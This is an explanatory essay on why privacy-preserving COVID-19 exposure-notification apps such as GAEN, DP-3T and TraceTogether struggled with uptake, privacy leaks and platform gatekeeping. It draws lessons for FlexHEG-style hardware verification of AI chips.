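# Why privacy-preserving exposure-notification apps struggled, and what that implies for hardware verification of AI

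## What were exposure-notification apps, and why compare them with AI chips?

Exposure-notification apps were phone apps that warned people when they had been near someone who later tested positive for COVID-19, without telling anyone who had met whom. Health authorities began releasing them in 2020 to help with contact tracing, in which staff ask an infected person who they have been close to and then call those people. Contact tracing is slow, and people often passed the virus on before they felt ill, so many calls came too late. A phone could send the warning much faster. Most of the apps used the Google and Apple Exposure Notification framework (GAEN), which the two companies built into Android and iOS. Over 80 countries eventually adopted it, according to Kendall (2026), who worked on the British app. In most of them only a minority of people used the app, and researchers still disagree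 about how much good it did.

Other engineers now want something similar from computer hardware. AI developers rely on AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors specialised for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. "Compute" is short for computing power. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, often measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The first reason the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives for using compute as a checkpoint is that frontier AI cannot do without it. A government checking whether a company or a rival state is following a rule about AI could therefore start with the chips. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce.

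What a chip is working on is often a trade secret or a state secret, so many hardware verification proposals would have the chip prove one narrow fact, such as where it is or how large a training run was, and hide everything else. Exposure-notification apps also had to reveal one narrow fact and hide the rest, and because they went out to tens of millions of people, there is a record of how that approach worked in practice.

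Both the apps and the chip proposals use cryptography. A cryptographic key is a long, random, secret number that lets its holder scramble, unscramble or reproduce data in ways nobody else can. A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, changing one letter gives an unrelated string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the input. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The apps relied mostly on keys and hashes. The chip proposals also need signatures, so that whoever reads a chip's report can tell that a genuine chip produced it.

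### One encounter under GAEN

Google and Apple's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* describes two strangers, Alice and Bob, who sit a few feet apart and have a long conversation. Suppose they talk for 25 minutes on a Tuesday afternoon, and both have exposure notifications turned on.

At the start of the day each phone drew a random 16-byte number, the day's key. Under Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020), the phone keeps the last 14 of these and never broadcasts them. What it does broadcast is a short-lived identifier, which it computes from the key in two steps:

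- second key = HKDF(daily key, "EN-RPIK")
- identifier = AES(second key, "EN-RPI" + interval number)

HKDF is a standard hash-based method for deriving one key from another, and AES is a standard cipher. The interval number counts ten-minute blocks, of which a day has 144. Anyone with the day's key can recompute all 144 identifiers. Without the key, the identifiers look random, and an eavesdropper can't tell from the identifiers alone that two of them came from the same phone.

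Bob's phone broadcasts its current identifier every 200 to 270 milliseconds, the rate in Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020). Every 10 to 20 minutes it changes the identifier and its Bluetooth address together, since an unchanged address would link the old identifier to the new one. Over 25 minutes, it sends between 5,500 and 7,500 broadcasts under two or three identifiers. Alice's phone picks up only a sample of them, because constant scanning would drain the battery. At the minimum rate of one scan every five minutes, it logs perhaps five readings, each with a time and a signal strength. So far, both phones have sent out only random strings.

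On Friday Bob tests positive. The health authority confirms the result, in many countries by giving Bob a code to type in. With Bob's consent, his phone uploads its recent daily keys, including Tuesday's, to a server, which adds them to a list that every participating phone downloads at least once a day. Alice's phone recomputes the 144 identifiers for each key on the list and looks for them in its own log. It accepts a match if the scan was within two hours of when the identifier should have been sent, and it finds one for Tuesday's key.

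Alice's phone then scores the contact. Each broadcast from Bob's phone included its transmission strength in encrypted form, which Alice's phone can decrypt with the published key. Transmitted strength minus received strength gives the attenuation, and a lower attenuation suggests a shorter distance. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory describe how the phone sorts the minutes into distance bands ("immediate", "near", "moderate" and "other") and weights them by band and by how infectious the other person probably was. The phone adds up the day's score and alerts the user if the total passes a threshold. The health authority chooses the weights and the threshold. Suppose it counts near minutes in full and moderate minutes at half, and sets the threshold at 15. If Alice's phone recorded 15 minutes in the near band and 10 in the moderate one, the score is 15 + 5 = 20, and Alice gets an alert.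 The app may give the day of the contact, but not the hour, the place or Bob's name. Bob never learns whether the upload reached anyone.

The weak point in this chain is the distance estimate. Signal strength changes with how a person holds the phone, according to Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). Experiments in *Google/Apple Exposure Notification Due Diligence* showed that the framework also filtered the readings in a way that could make two phones seem further apart than they were. The engineers reasonably point out in *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2022) that the aim was to estimate exposure over time, and that the two-metre rule was itself only an approximation. Still, an app's result came from applying a threshold to an uncertain estimate.

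### What a central server would have known

Singapore's TraceTogether, one of the earliest apps, handled the same meeting differently, as *Lessons From Contact-Tracing and Exposure-Notification Apps* (Landau, 2021) describes. The two phones swap and store identifiers, much as under GAEN, but when Bob tests positive, his phone uploads the identifiers it *received*. The health ministry then does the matching and learns that Bob and Alice were together and for how long. Under GAEN, Bob uploads the identifiers his phone *sent*, and Alice's phone does the matching.

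Engineers call the first design centralised and the second decentralised. France built a centralised app on a protocol called ROBERT. Britain's first app was also centralised. The health service tried it on the Isle of Wight, then abandoned it and moved to GAEN in June 2020.

A central server makes contact tracing easier for the health authority, but it also exposes users to anyone who gains control of it. In these designs the server issues the identifiers and links each one to a registered user, so its operator can identify the person behind any recorded Bluetooth signal and see who met whom, even among people who never tested positive. Singapore's police gained access to TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. The European Parliament had called for decentralised contact-tracing apps in an April 2020 resolution.

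The best-known decentralised protocol in Europe was DP-3T, which Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, set out that spring. Its low-cost version has one neat trick. On day *t* the phone holds a seed SK(t), and the next day's seed is the hash of it:

- SK(t+1) = H(SK(t))

An infected user uploads a single seed, from the first day when they were probably contagious. Other phones can use it to compute the seeds for every later day, but not for earlier days, because a hash cannot be reversed. However, anyone who has been recording Bluetooth signals can then link all of that person's identifiers across those days. GAEN is very similar but draws a fresh random key each day, so identifiers can be linked only within a 24-hour period. This increases the upload to as many as 14 keys, or 224 bytes, which seems a small drawback.

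Health authorities gave up more. *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification*, a 2023 post-mortem by Masel, Petrie and colleagues, lists what they had to do without. Under GAEN, an alerted phone could release the day, length and signal strength of a contact, but not the key that had triggered the alert. If Alice tested positive after an alert triggered by Bob's key, nobody could link the two cases. Contact tracers therefore could not use the app to reconstruct chains of infection or find the gathering where a cluster began. Scientists could not use it to re-estimate how long people stayed infectious as new variants appeared. Singapore used its central data to cut the time for manual contact tracing from four days to under two, and used the number of contacts per case in setting its distancing rules.

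Petrie proposed a compromise in which a user who received an alert and then tested positive could explicitly consent to give the health authority the key that had triggered the alert. Apple rejected it as a threat to privacy. Masel and colleagues reply that any loss of privacy would have been the user's own decision. That seems right for Alice, who received the alert, but less clearly so for Bob, whose key triggered it, because he consented only to an anonymous warning.

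### Why two companies could set the terms

An ordinary app could not do this job on an iPhone, because Apple's rules for background Bluetooth prevented two iPhones from detecting each other when the app was not on screen, as it wouldn't be for most of the day. Several governments wanted Apple to lift the restriction for their own apps. According to *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (2020), Apple refused, and Apple and Google then built their own platform, perhaps to avoid being pushed into opening Bluetooth to any app, whatever its privacy risks.

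That made Apple and Google gatekeepers, companies whose product everyone else had to build on. They let only public health authorities use it, allowed one app per country or US state, and barred the apps from using location data. CoEpi, a volunteer project that wanted to send warnings based on symptoms, applied to Apple's store twice, the second time with the backing of a county health department in Washington state, and failed both times. The companies also rejected an update to the British app that would have let users who tested positive upload the list of venues they had checked in to. France and Australia ended up relying mainly on venue check-ins. Singapore kept its own protocol and handed out Bluetooth tokens. India could manage without Apple because few Indians have iPhones.

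In one exchange that Masel and colleagues describe, developers asked for the timing of an exposure relative to the infected person's first symptoms, which would have made the risk scores more accurate. Apple replied that this would create a vulnerability that Google had worked out in detail but Apple could not remember.

These complaints come from people whose ideas Apple turned down, and Masel and Petrie both hold equity in a company that distributed an exposure-notification app, so the complaints should be discounted somewhat. But the DP-3T team, whose design the companies largely adopted, reported the same dependence. Troncoso and colleagues write that GAEN's constraints "went beyond the necessary integration". GAEN's first version gave apps only a summary of each exposure. Swiss, Spanish, Portuguese and Estonian epidemiologists wanted to add up exposure over a whole day, so their apps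 had to query the system repeatedly, which delayed some alerts by up to eight hours. Owners of older phones such as the iPhone 6 waited six months for support, and a fair number lost interest.

### What the DP-3T team found hard

Troncoso and colleagues helped launch apps in Switzerland, Germany, Portugal, Belgium and Estonia, and most of the problems they met were outside the protocol. To prevent false alarms by pranksters, a person who tested positive needed a code to unlock the upload that triggered alerts. Issuing these codes looked simple but was difficult because, in most countries, the health system had no digital route from laboratory to patient. Test results sat in unconnected databases, and staff passed on codes by telephone or text message. This step and the call that alerted users were meant to make to the health service were the least reliable parts of the system. Estonia avoided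 codes by connecting its app to national health records, but some patients had no way to log in with the strong identification it required.

Private information also leaked in ways that the protocol did not cover. Only people with positive tests upload keys, so anyone who sees an upload on the network learns that somebody is infected, even if the upload is encrypted. The standard fix is for every phone to send dummy uploads at random. To make these indistinguishable from real uploads, the engineers needed to know how often people would upload keys, which nobody knew for a new service. They settled for plausible deniability, a standard that academic cryptographers tend to look down on.

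The uploaded keys contain no information about who a person is or where they have been, and the engineers had expected countries to exchange them freely. But legal experts classed the keys as pseudonymous personal data under European privacy law, which delayed the server that eventually connected the apps of 14 EU countries. Countries also scored risk differently, so one with a simple formula might have to collect extra data for a neighbour with a complicated one. Each extra field made infected users a little easier to single out.

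### Leaks in practice

In *Mind the GAP*, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2020) built tools to attack the finished system using ordinary phones and Raspberry Pis, which are cheap hobbyist computers. With sniffers in several places, they could profile the movements of infected users and possibly identify them. They could also pick up identifiers in one place and replay them in another to create false contacts. The matching step's two-hour tolerance leaves enough time for this replay. Both attacks require effort and equipment on site, and neither gives the attacker a database of everyone's contacts.

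One leak came through Android's system log and did not involve a flaw in the cryptography. In February 2021, the privacy-analysis firm AppCensus told Google that Android phones were writing the identifiers into this log, a file used to diagnose crashes. Ordinary apps cannot read it, but apps that manufacturers install at the factory often can. A stock Xiaomi Redmi Note 9 had 54 preinstalled apps that could read the log and a Samsung Galaxy A11 had 89, according to Silicon UK's *Android ‘Exposes’ Covid-19 Contact Tracing Data*. Someone who combined the logs could have worked out a user's location history and social contacts, and sometimes whether the user was infected. OpenCVE's *CVE-2021-31815* (2021) rates the flaw's severity at only 3.3 out of 10, and AppleInsider reported no sign that any app had exploited it. AppCensus said the fix required deleting a few inessential lines, but Google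 was still rolling it out more than two months after the report.

The protocol held up roughly as its designers had claimed, but the phone around it did not quite hold up. Users could not have checked either one. Google shipped its half of the framework inside Google Play Services, which updates itself silently, with almost no public notes and no way to opt out.

### The case for the comparison

The closest parallel with chips is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal to put a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to prove that the chip's owner is following agreed rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo that launched the idea, promises "local and privacy preserving compliance verification" with no need for a central chip registry, location tracking or human inspectors. This repeats the argument for decentralised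 apps, which was to run the check on the device and share only the result. In a fuller report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), also titled *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the owner reviews anything that leaves the chip, and the processor accepts new rules only when a set number of parties have signed them.

The arguments about privacy are also similar. Masel and colleagues wrote that the apps' supposed trade-off between privacy and effectiveness was misleading, and that with enough ingenuity there might be no need to compromise. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, later called the choice between verifiability and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy".

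Both kinds of system also need wide participation. Alice's alert depended on Bob's phone as well as her own. The FlexHEG memo presents limits on the size of training runs as possible only if all high-performance AI chips carry the mechanism, since a developer with enough unequipped chips could train on those instead.

Exposure-notification apps and AI chips differ in at least two important ways. Alice had no reason to deceive her own phone, and the alert was for her benefit, but a chip's owner may have a strong motive to cheat, and the report goes to somebody else. That is why Petrie and colleagues want their enclosure to withstand tampering by a state. The app designers also relied on phones that people already owned because new hardware for the public would have taken too long, whereas FlexHEG requires new hardware by definition. The apps are therefore better evidence about adoption, gatekeepers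 and trust than about how well a secure processor resists attack.

### The people who worked on both

At least one person, James Petrie, moved from the first problem to the second. He signed the 2023 post-mortem from the University of Waterloo's applied mathematics department and Oxford's Big Data Institute. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *James Petrie*, lists a Waterloo doctorate on decentralised contact tracing and a postdoctoral post at the Big Data Institute. It gives his current job as leading work on compute security and governance at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies. He is also first author of the FlexHEG reports, including Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II*, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned.

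According to Foresight Institute's *Covid Watch*, an account of a prize that his group won in 2023, Petrie brought a decentralised design to the volunteer project Covid Watch in February 2020, and the group shared it with Apple in March, a month before Apple and Google announced their own design, GAEN. It is unclear whether his design influenced theirs. The DP-3T team says that its own protocol heavily influenced GAEN, and several groups published similar designs within weeks of each other. Petrie's doctoral thesis, *Decentralized contact tracing protocols and a risk analysis approach to pandemic control* (2022), concludes that decentralised contact tracing can suppress a disease when participation is high, but that designs that are both robust and socially acceptable need more work.

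Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, is a second, weaker link. In 2020 his Montreal institute, Mila, developed COVI, an app that used machine learning to predict each user's risk of infection, and he co-wrote the *COVI White Paper* (Alsdurf, Belliveau and colleagues, 2020). According to The Logic's *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact tracing app*, Canada's government decided against COVI because it was uncomfortable with the amount of data the app would collect, and seemed set to choose one built on GAEN. In *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic*, Bengio accepted the decision and acknowledged the public argument over privacy and governance. Four years later, the FlexHEG memo and the interim report by Petrie and colleagues appeared on his personal website. The memo is unsigned and Bengio is not an author of the report, so this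 is evidence only of support. COVI does not come up in the memo.

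## Why did so few people use the apps?

An app could warn someone about a contact only if both people had exposure notifications turned on. If a fifth of people had them on and people mixed at random, both people would have them on in just 4% of meetings (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). At 34% uptake the figure is about 12%, and at 90% it is 81%. The real figures were somewhat higher because, as Masel and colleagues point out, people who use an app tend to have friends who use it too. Even so, an app with modest uptake missed most of the contacts it was meant to detect.

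### What the uptake figures count

Uptake should mean the share of a population with the app installed and working. Many published figures instead count downloads, which include people who deleted the app or never switched it on. Seto, in *Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, divides downloads by the whole population to get about 15% for Canada in December 2020, while Masel and colleagues give 8%. Seto's figure of 1.4% for Germany in July 2020 is almost certainly a mistake. In a survey from around that time, 29% of Germans said they were using the app (cited in Fast and Schnurr, 2026, *Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing*).

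Measured uptake of Britain's app depends heavily on the denominator. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* (Exley, Boadu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the smartphone users in a long-running survey of England and Wales had installed it. By July 2022 the app had more than 31 million downloads. But in 2020 and 2021 only 17–25% of the population had switched on its Bluetooth exchange, which the app needed to detect contacts.

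Singapore's figure of over 90% counts everyone who had downloaded the TraceTogether app or collected a token, the small Bluetooth device for people without a suitable phone (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *TraceTogether-Only SafeEntry To Start From 1 June 2021*, 2021). A token with a dead battery still counted. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* (Chow, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system had 5.95 million registered users by February 2022, more than the country's 2021 population of 5.45 million. Short-term visitors explain much of the excess. In November 2020, TIME compared downloads in the United States with the number of adults in each state.

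| Place | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | over 90% (April 2021) | Residents with the app or a token | Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information |
| England and Wales | about 50% (2020–21) | Surveyed smartphone users with the app installed | Exley and colleagues |
| Germany | about 34% | Population using the app | Masel and colleagues |
| England and Wales | 17–25% (2020–21) | Population with Bluetooth exchange on | Masel and colleagues |
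| Switzerland | 19% | Reported adoption rate | Masel and colleagues |
| New Zealand | 13% | Reported adoption rate | Masel and colleagues |
| Netherlands | 10–16% | Reported adoption rate | Masel and colleagues |
| Canada | 8% | Reported adoption rate | Masel and colleagues |
| Virginia | 10.6% (November 2020) | Downloads as a share of adults | TIME |
| Wyoming | 1.1% (November 2020) | Downloads as a share of adults | TIME |

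An infected user also had to agree to warn others, a step these figures don't cover. In Singapore's Delta and Omicron waves, 93.3% of people who tested positive had a registered device, but only 52.2% of those uploaded their data. So just under half of all cases (227,358 of 466,849) could set off a warning. At the University of Arizona, intensive marketing got the app onto the phones of 46% of cases on campus, and 25% of cases claimed the code that would let them upload.

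A national average can also mislead because it doesn't show who had the app. During lockdowns, essential workers were the people catching the virus, and once staying at home became optional, young adults accounted for a disproportionate share of cases. An app popular with cautious people who worked from home would have been less effective than surveys suggested.

### Getting the app onto phones

Most people could have used an app if they had wanted to. When Germany launched its Corona-Warn-App, 81% of adults in one sample had the phone and skills to use it, but only 35% were willing to, according to *How Identification With the Social Environment and With the Government*. In the survey that Fast and Schnurr cite, 85% of Germans had heard of the app and half thought it would change nothing.

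Many Americans never heard of their state's app, and many states never had one. By early November 2020, only ten states and Washington, D.C., had released one to the general public. Each state had to hire its own developer, which health departments had little experience doing. The head of Zero, a non-profit that made pandemic software, told TIME of being passed from the health department to the governor's office, then to the chief information officer, then to a mayor's office. Nevada's app recorded no exposures in September 2020, when the state had more than 10,000 new cases.

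Advertising seems to have helped. Virginia spent $0.18 per resident on promoting its app, and 10.6% of adults adopted it. Delaware spent $0.11 and reached 7.3% adoption. Nevada's private partners spent about $0.03 and reached 2.9%, while Wyoming spent nothing and reached 1.1%. With only four states, the match between spending and adoption could be a coincidence, and a government that pays for advertising has probably made other efforts as well. Still, a Nevada health official complained that people kept saying they didn't know the state had an app.

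In September 2020 Apple and Google tried to remove the obstacles with Exposure Notifications Express (ENX), a ready-made system that a state could set up by choosing from a short list of options. On Android it generated a simple app, while on iPhones it was a switch in the Settings menu, and phones in participating states prompted their owners to turn it on. Apple argued that a switch would put off fewer people than an app they had to download.

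Uptake in ENX states never matched that of the better European apps, according to Masel and colleagues. This suggests that friction was not the main reason for low uptake, since ENX had prompts and easy sign-up. Linux Foundation Public Health, an open-source group that advised health authorities, still judged in May 2021 that these features had "meaningful effects". Both could be right, because ENX may have done better than American states would have managed by themselves and still fallen well short of Britain, which had a national campaign and one health service.

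Nobody ran a fair trial of ENX against custom apps in the United States. The prompts made a fair comparison harder because at first only ENX had them. When developers pointed this out, Google immediately offered the same prompts for custom apps, but Apple declined to.

Friction mattered more after a positive test. Washington state at first relied on overstretched contact tracers to read out upload codes by phone. After it began sending codes automatically by text message, the number of codes claimed per hundred cases rose from 1.8 to 9.6. Masel and colleagues warn that both numbers are upper bounds, since some people installed the system only after the text arrived. The fivefold rise is still larger than any increase the states reported from advertising.

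### Giving people a reason of their own

Installing the app mostly protected other people. It warned users after they had been exposed, too late to prevent their own infection, mainly so that they wouldn't infect others. Some people would reasonably have seen little benefit to themselves in using it.

The British and German apps gave people other reasons to install them. From September 2020, venues in England had to collect visitors' contact details, and visitors could scan a QR code with the app instead of writing them down. The app also let people order tests and get results. Germany connected its app to more than 10,000 test providers, and when it later added the European Union's digital COVID-19 certificates, another wave of people installed it. Masel and colleagues regard these extra functions as the key to both apps' relatively high uptake.

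The gap between installation and use fits this explanation. Many people in England and Wales who had the British app kept its Bluetooth exchange turned off. Some people in both countries got their test results but refused to notify their contacts. Exley and colleagues also found that support for the British app fell while installation stayed roughly level. The share of respondents in supportive groups fell from 56% in October 2020 to 29% in December 2021, though the survey's groupings changed partway through. Some people may have kept the app because it helped them get into pubs, and others because deleting an app takes more effort than ignoring it.

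Check-in systems without Bluetooth were even more popular. In an Australian survey, 61.9% of people said they always checked in at venues, digitally or on paper, and only 3.8% said they never did. In Germany, 40% of people had downloaded Luca, a private check-in app, or found it appealing, though it did little for contact tracing.

Checking in was useful largely because a rule or a doorman required it, and certificates were useful because venues demanded them. In England the law required contact details, and the app was the least annoying way to give them. So these cases are partly evidence that compulsion, rather than the bundled functions themselves, increased use.

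Survey experiments avoid that problem, but they measure only what people say they would do. In several of them, researchers described imaginary apps and asked respondents which ones they would install. Benefits such as priority testing raised stated uptake, in some designs to above 60% in Germany and Britain, according to a review in *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future*. People install apps less often than they say they will, and Fast and Schnurr confirmed this for the German app by comparing hypothetical answers with verified installations.

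### Payments and messages

Fast and Schnurr also ran one of the few randomised trials that checked whether people actually installed and kept an app. A month after the Corona-Warn-App came out, they assigned university students to one of four conditions:

- no payment
- payment on installing the app
- a bonus for those who installed it and still had contact tracing on after 14 days
- a choice between taking the money and giving it to charity

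Payment worked at first. After 14 days, up to three times as many students in the paid groups had contact tracing running as in the unpaid group. There was no sign that money put off people who wanted to help for its own sake, as some economists had feared and as it sometimes has with blood donation. The charity option had no added effect. Immediate payment led more students to install the app, but delayed payment led more of the installers to keep using it, so the two worked about equally well.

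When the researchers ran a surprise follow-up eight months later, the paid groups no longer had significantly more active users than the unpaid one. Students who had installed the app for money were more likely to have switched it off, having noticed the drawbacks of running it and little benefit. The app worked silently in the background, so it gave them few chances to form a habit or see a result. The experiment covered only students, who may respond to small payments more than other people do. Still, the results suggest that a single payment increases use only temporarily, and Fast and Schnurr recommend recurring payments instead.

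Messages are cheaper than payments, and less predictable. Sharif, Dixon and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Nudges on Downloads of COVID-19 Exposure Notification Apps*, emailed 39,937 members of a Pennsylvania health insurer about the state's app. They randomly varied two things: whether the email stressed the benefit to the reader or to other people, and whether it added that over 650,000 Pennsylvanians had already downloaded the app. Of the people who opened the email, these shares clicked the download link:

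| | No mention of other users | "Over 650 000" had downloaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to others | 17.7% | 8.4% |
| Benefit to the reader | 9.0% | 8.3% |

Telling readers that 650,000 people had already joined, a common advertising tactic, cut the response to the best email by more than half. Sharif and colleagues suggest that readers thought their own help was less needed because so many others had joined. Readers may instead have taken the number as a sign that the app had flopped, since 650,000 is about one in twenty Pennsylvanians.

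The trial shows that wording can double the click rate, but even the best email produced only 744 clicks from 9,993 recipients (7.4%). Some of those clicks may not have led to an installation.

### Compulsion in Singapore and India

Singapore looks like the major exception, and it matters whether people there adopted the app voluntarily. Masel and colleagues contradict themselves on this. In one passage, they write that opt-in adoption passed 90% before the app was required for entering public places. In another, they write that adoption became nearly universal only after the app became the only way to complete compulsory check-in.

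Only 20–25% of Singapore's population had downloaded TraceTogether while it was purely voluntary, according to Android Central's *Singapore introduces highly-invasive, mandatory COVID-19 surveillance*. SafeEntry, a separate system, already required people to check in at many venues, but they could use an ordinary phone camera or an identity card. In August 2020 the government began trials at selected venues that accepted only TraceTogether for check-in. On 20 October it announced plans to extend this rule to all popular venues, including workplaces, schools and shopping malls, by the end of the year, according to the ministry's *Enable Further Safer Reopening With SafeEntry And TraceTogether Programme* (2020).

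Nine days after that announcement, almost 3 million people, a little over half the population, were using the system, according to *TraceTogether and SafeEntry* from Singapore's Ministry of Health. The Nation's *Contact tracing process shortened with almost 90% of Singapore residents using TraceTogether* gives uptake as passing 70% on 21 December and reaching almost 90% by late February 2021. The government had meanwhile postponed the nationwide rule until everyone had had a chance to collect a token. On 22 April it announced that uptake had passed 90%, and the rule took effect on 17 May, two weeks earlier than planned, according to the ministry's *TraceTogether-Only SafeEntry Brought Forward To 17 May 2021* (2021).

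Singapore passed 90% before nationwide compulsion, but adoption was only loosely opt-in, because for the last six months everyone knew that compulsion was coming. Chow and colleagues, several of whom worked for the health ministry, attributed the high uptake to the link with entry to public places. Malay Mail (2020) supports this explanation, reporting in December that officials thought some people were holding out because they believed SafeEntry was enough. That belief was reasonable until TraceTogether became the only way to use SafeEntry.

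Two other things changed at the same time. The government had tied the next stage of reopening to 70% participation, according to the opposition leader Pritam Singh's parliamentary speech *COVID-19 Temporary Measures Amendment Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (2021), so people had a collective reward to aim for. It was also handing out free tokens. Residents had collected about 562,000 by the end of October, according to Singapore's Ministry of Health, and more than 1.75 million by 21 December, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *TraceTogether Adoption Surpasses 70%* (2020). That increase is larger than the total growth in users over the same weeks, so late adopters were mostly collecting tokens at community centres, and some of them would have had no smartphone for the app.

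India's case is simpler and less well documented. Masel and colleagues, one of whom worked on India's app, write that uptake of Aarogya Setu "skyrocketed" after the government required smartphone owners to have it if they wanted to move freely in public areas. In China, where people had to show a coloured health code at checkpoints to get around their cities, downloads reached about 64% of the population by April 2020.

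Compulsion was far more reliable than persuasion at getting people to carry a device, but much weaker at getting them to upload their data. Uploading stayed voluntary in Singapore, and in the Delta and Omicron waves about half of the cases who had a device declined or never got round to it. Chow and colleagues suggest that this was partly because of pandemic fatigue and partly because health officers no longer phoned most cases to encourage them. Masel and colleagues give an undated consent rate of 70–80% for Singapore, so willingness may well have fallen over time.

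### The setting nobody got to try

GAEN could have reached nearly every modern smartphone without any campaign, because Apple and Google controlled both operating systems and could have made phones broadcast and record identifiers by default. They made GAEN opt-in instead. Masel and colleagues regard this as the great missed opportunity, and note that Apple's "Find My" service, which uses Bluetooth in a similar way to locate lost devices, was on by default.

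Users would have lost little privacy, since each phone's log would still have stayed on that phone. They would still have given consent at the two points where it mattered, when Bob decided whether to warn people and when Alice decided what to do about a warning.

In the earlier example, where a fifth of people turn the system on, Alice's phone could log Bob's in 4% of meetings. If every phone broadcast by default and only receiving were optional, that would rise to 20%. Petrie proposed achieving the same result with the records phones already kept of nearby Wi-Fi networks. Anyone carrying a smartphone could then have been the source of a warning without setting anything up beforehand.

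That estimate assumes that people who never chose the system would upload their keys as readily as people who did. Singapore's experience suggests they wouldn't. Fewer uploads would have reduced the fivefold gain, but even a large reduction would have left some gain. Nobody has measured the effect, because only the two companies could have changed the default and they never did.

### What happened in Massachusetts

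Around 19 June 2021, an app called MassNotify began appearing on Android phones whose owners hadn't asked for it. How-To Geek's *Can Google and Apple Remotely Install Apps on Your Phone* reports that, based on users' accounts, it seems to have reached nearly every Android phone in Massachusetts and some outside the state. The app had no icon and no obvious way to open it.

Angry reviews followed. TechRadar's *Google is reportedly force-installing some Covid-19 tracking apps on Android* quotes people who called the app bloatware and spyware. Another user believed in its purpose but found that "installing it without so much as a notification is extremely alarming". Heimdal Security's *Massachusetts MassNotify Android COVID App Forcedly Installed by Google* reproduces Google's reply, which said the company had been working with the state's health department so that people could turn on notifications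 from their phone settings without downloading anything. Google said the app was on the phone but did nothing until the user enabled it.

People were furious about a default much milder than the one Masel and colleagues wanted. MassNotify changed the software on people's phones but still let them choose whether to take part. An update that also started the broadcasts would presumably have made people angrier.

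The reviews are weak evidence. People who write one-star reviews are a small and irritated sample, and none of these accounts measures whether fewer people in Massachusetts turned the system on. The secrecy may also have done more damage than installing the app by default. Google had put the underlying framework on Android phones just as quietly a year earlier, and far fewer people noticed, but MassNotify appeared in the list of installed apps under an unfamiliar name. The government might have faced less anger if it had announced the change on television and explained how to switch it off.

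### What Apple and Google stood to gain

Masel and colleagues argue that the companies chose opt-in because of their incentives. Working with health authorities took up employees' time and brought in no money. The companies could gain reputation, but they earned nearly all of it by being seen to cooperate. Preventing twice as many infections would hardly have improved their image further, while a privacy scandal could have hurt them badly, especially Apple, which sells itself on privacy. A company in that position does something visible, controls how the public sees it and avoids risks, but has little reason to care how well the system works.

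Brand protection explains a good deal, but a simpler explanation does too: people at Apple and Google may have sincerely believed that a system running by default would frighten the public and lower uptake. What happened in Massachusetts makes that belief look reasonable. Either motive would have led to opt-in, one app per country and a ban on location data, so we can't infer the motive from those decisions.

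A better test is to look at missed chances to improve the system without reducing privacy. Apple refused to show prompts for custom apps, although it was already showing them for ENX. The distance estimate used only one of Bluetooth's three channels and averaged the readings. Masel and colleagues think that using all three channels, or taking the median, would probably have been more accurate, but app developers could not change either setting. These cases fit the incentive argument better than sincere caution, though they are minor.

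The companies did sometimes spend effort or take risks to make the system more useful, which counts against the argument. With ENX, they had to maintain more relationships with state governments than if they had worked through a few outside developers. They later let users consent in advance, at the time of a test, so that warnings could go out as soon as a positive result arrived. Google also installed MassNotify silently to save people a download, a risk that a company whose first concern was avoiding a privacy row would probably not have taken.

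Apple and Google also handled the prompts differently, although by this argument they had much the same incentives. The reason may be something particular to Apple, whose business depends more on its reputation for privacy, or simply that different people made the decisions. Masel and colleagues conclude that if such companies are to be gatekeepers again, governments should urgently find ways to align the companies' incentives with public health.

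## Did strong privacy make people trust the apps?

Apple and others argued, as Masel and colleagues recall, that the key to getting people to install an app was to guarantee their privacy. Spelled out, the argument includes a step that usually went unstated:

1. Many people fear that a contact-tracing app will let the government watch them, and this fear stops them from installing it.
2. A decentralised design removes the danger, because no server ever learns who met whom.
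3. People will understand this, or take somebody's word for it.
4. So they will install the app.

The claim about the technology mostly held up, apart from leaks such as the one through Android's system log, but the claims about people held up less well.

### How many people did privacy put off?

Masel and colleagues, citing surveys from Switzerland and Australia, report that 20–25% of respondents gave privacy as their reason for not using the apps. SwissCovid matched contacts on the phone, while Australia's COVIDSafe sent an infected user's contact log to a government server. If on-phone matching had reassured people, far fewer Swiss than Australians should have named privacy. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't settle the matter, but they provide no evidence that the Swiss design reassured people.

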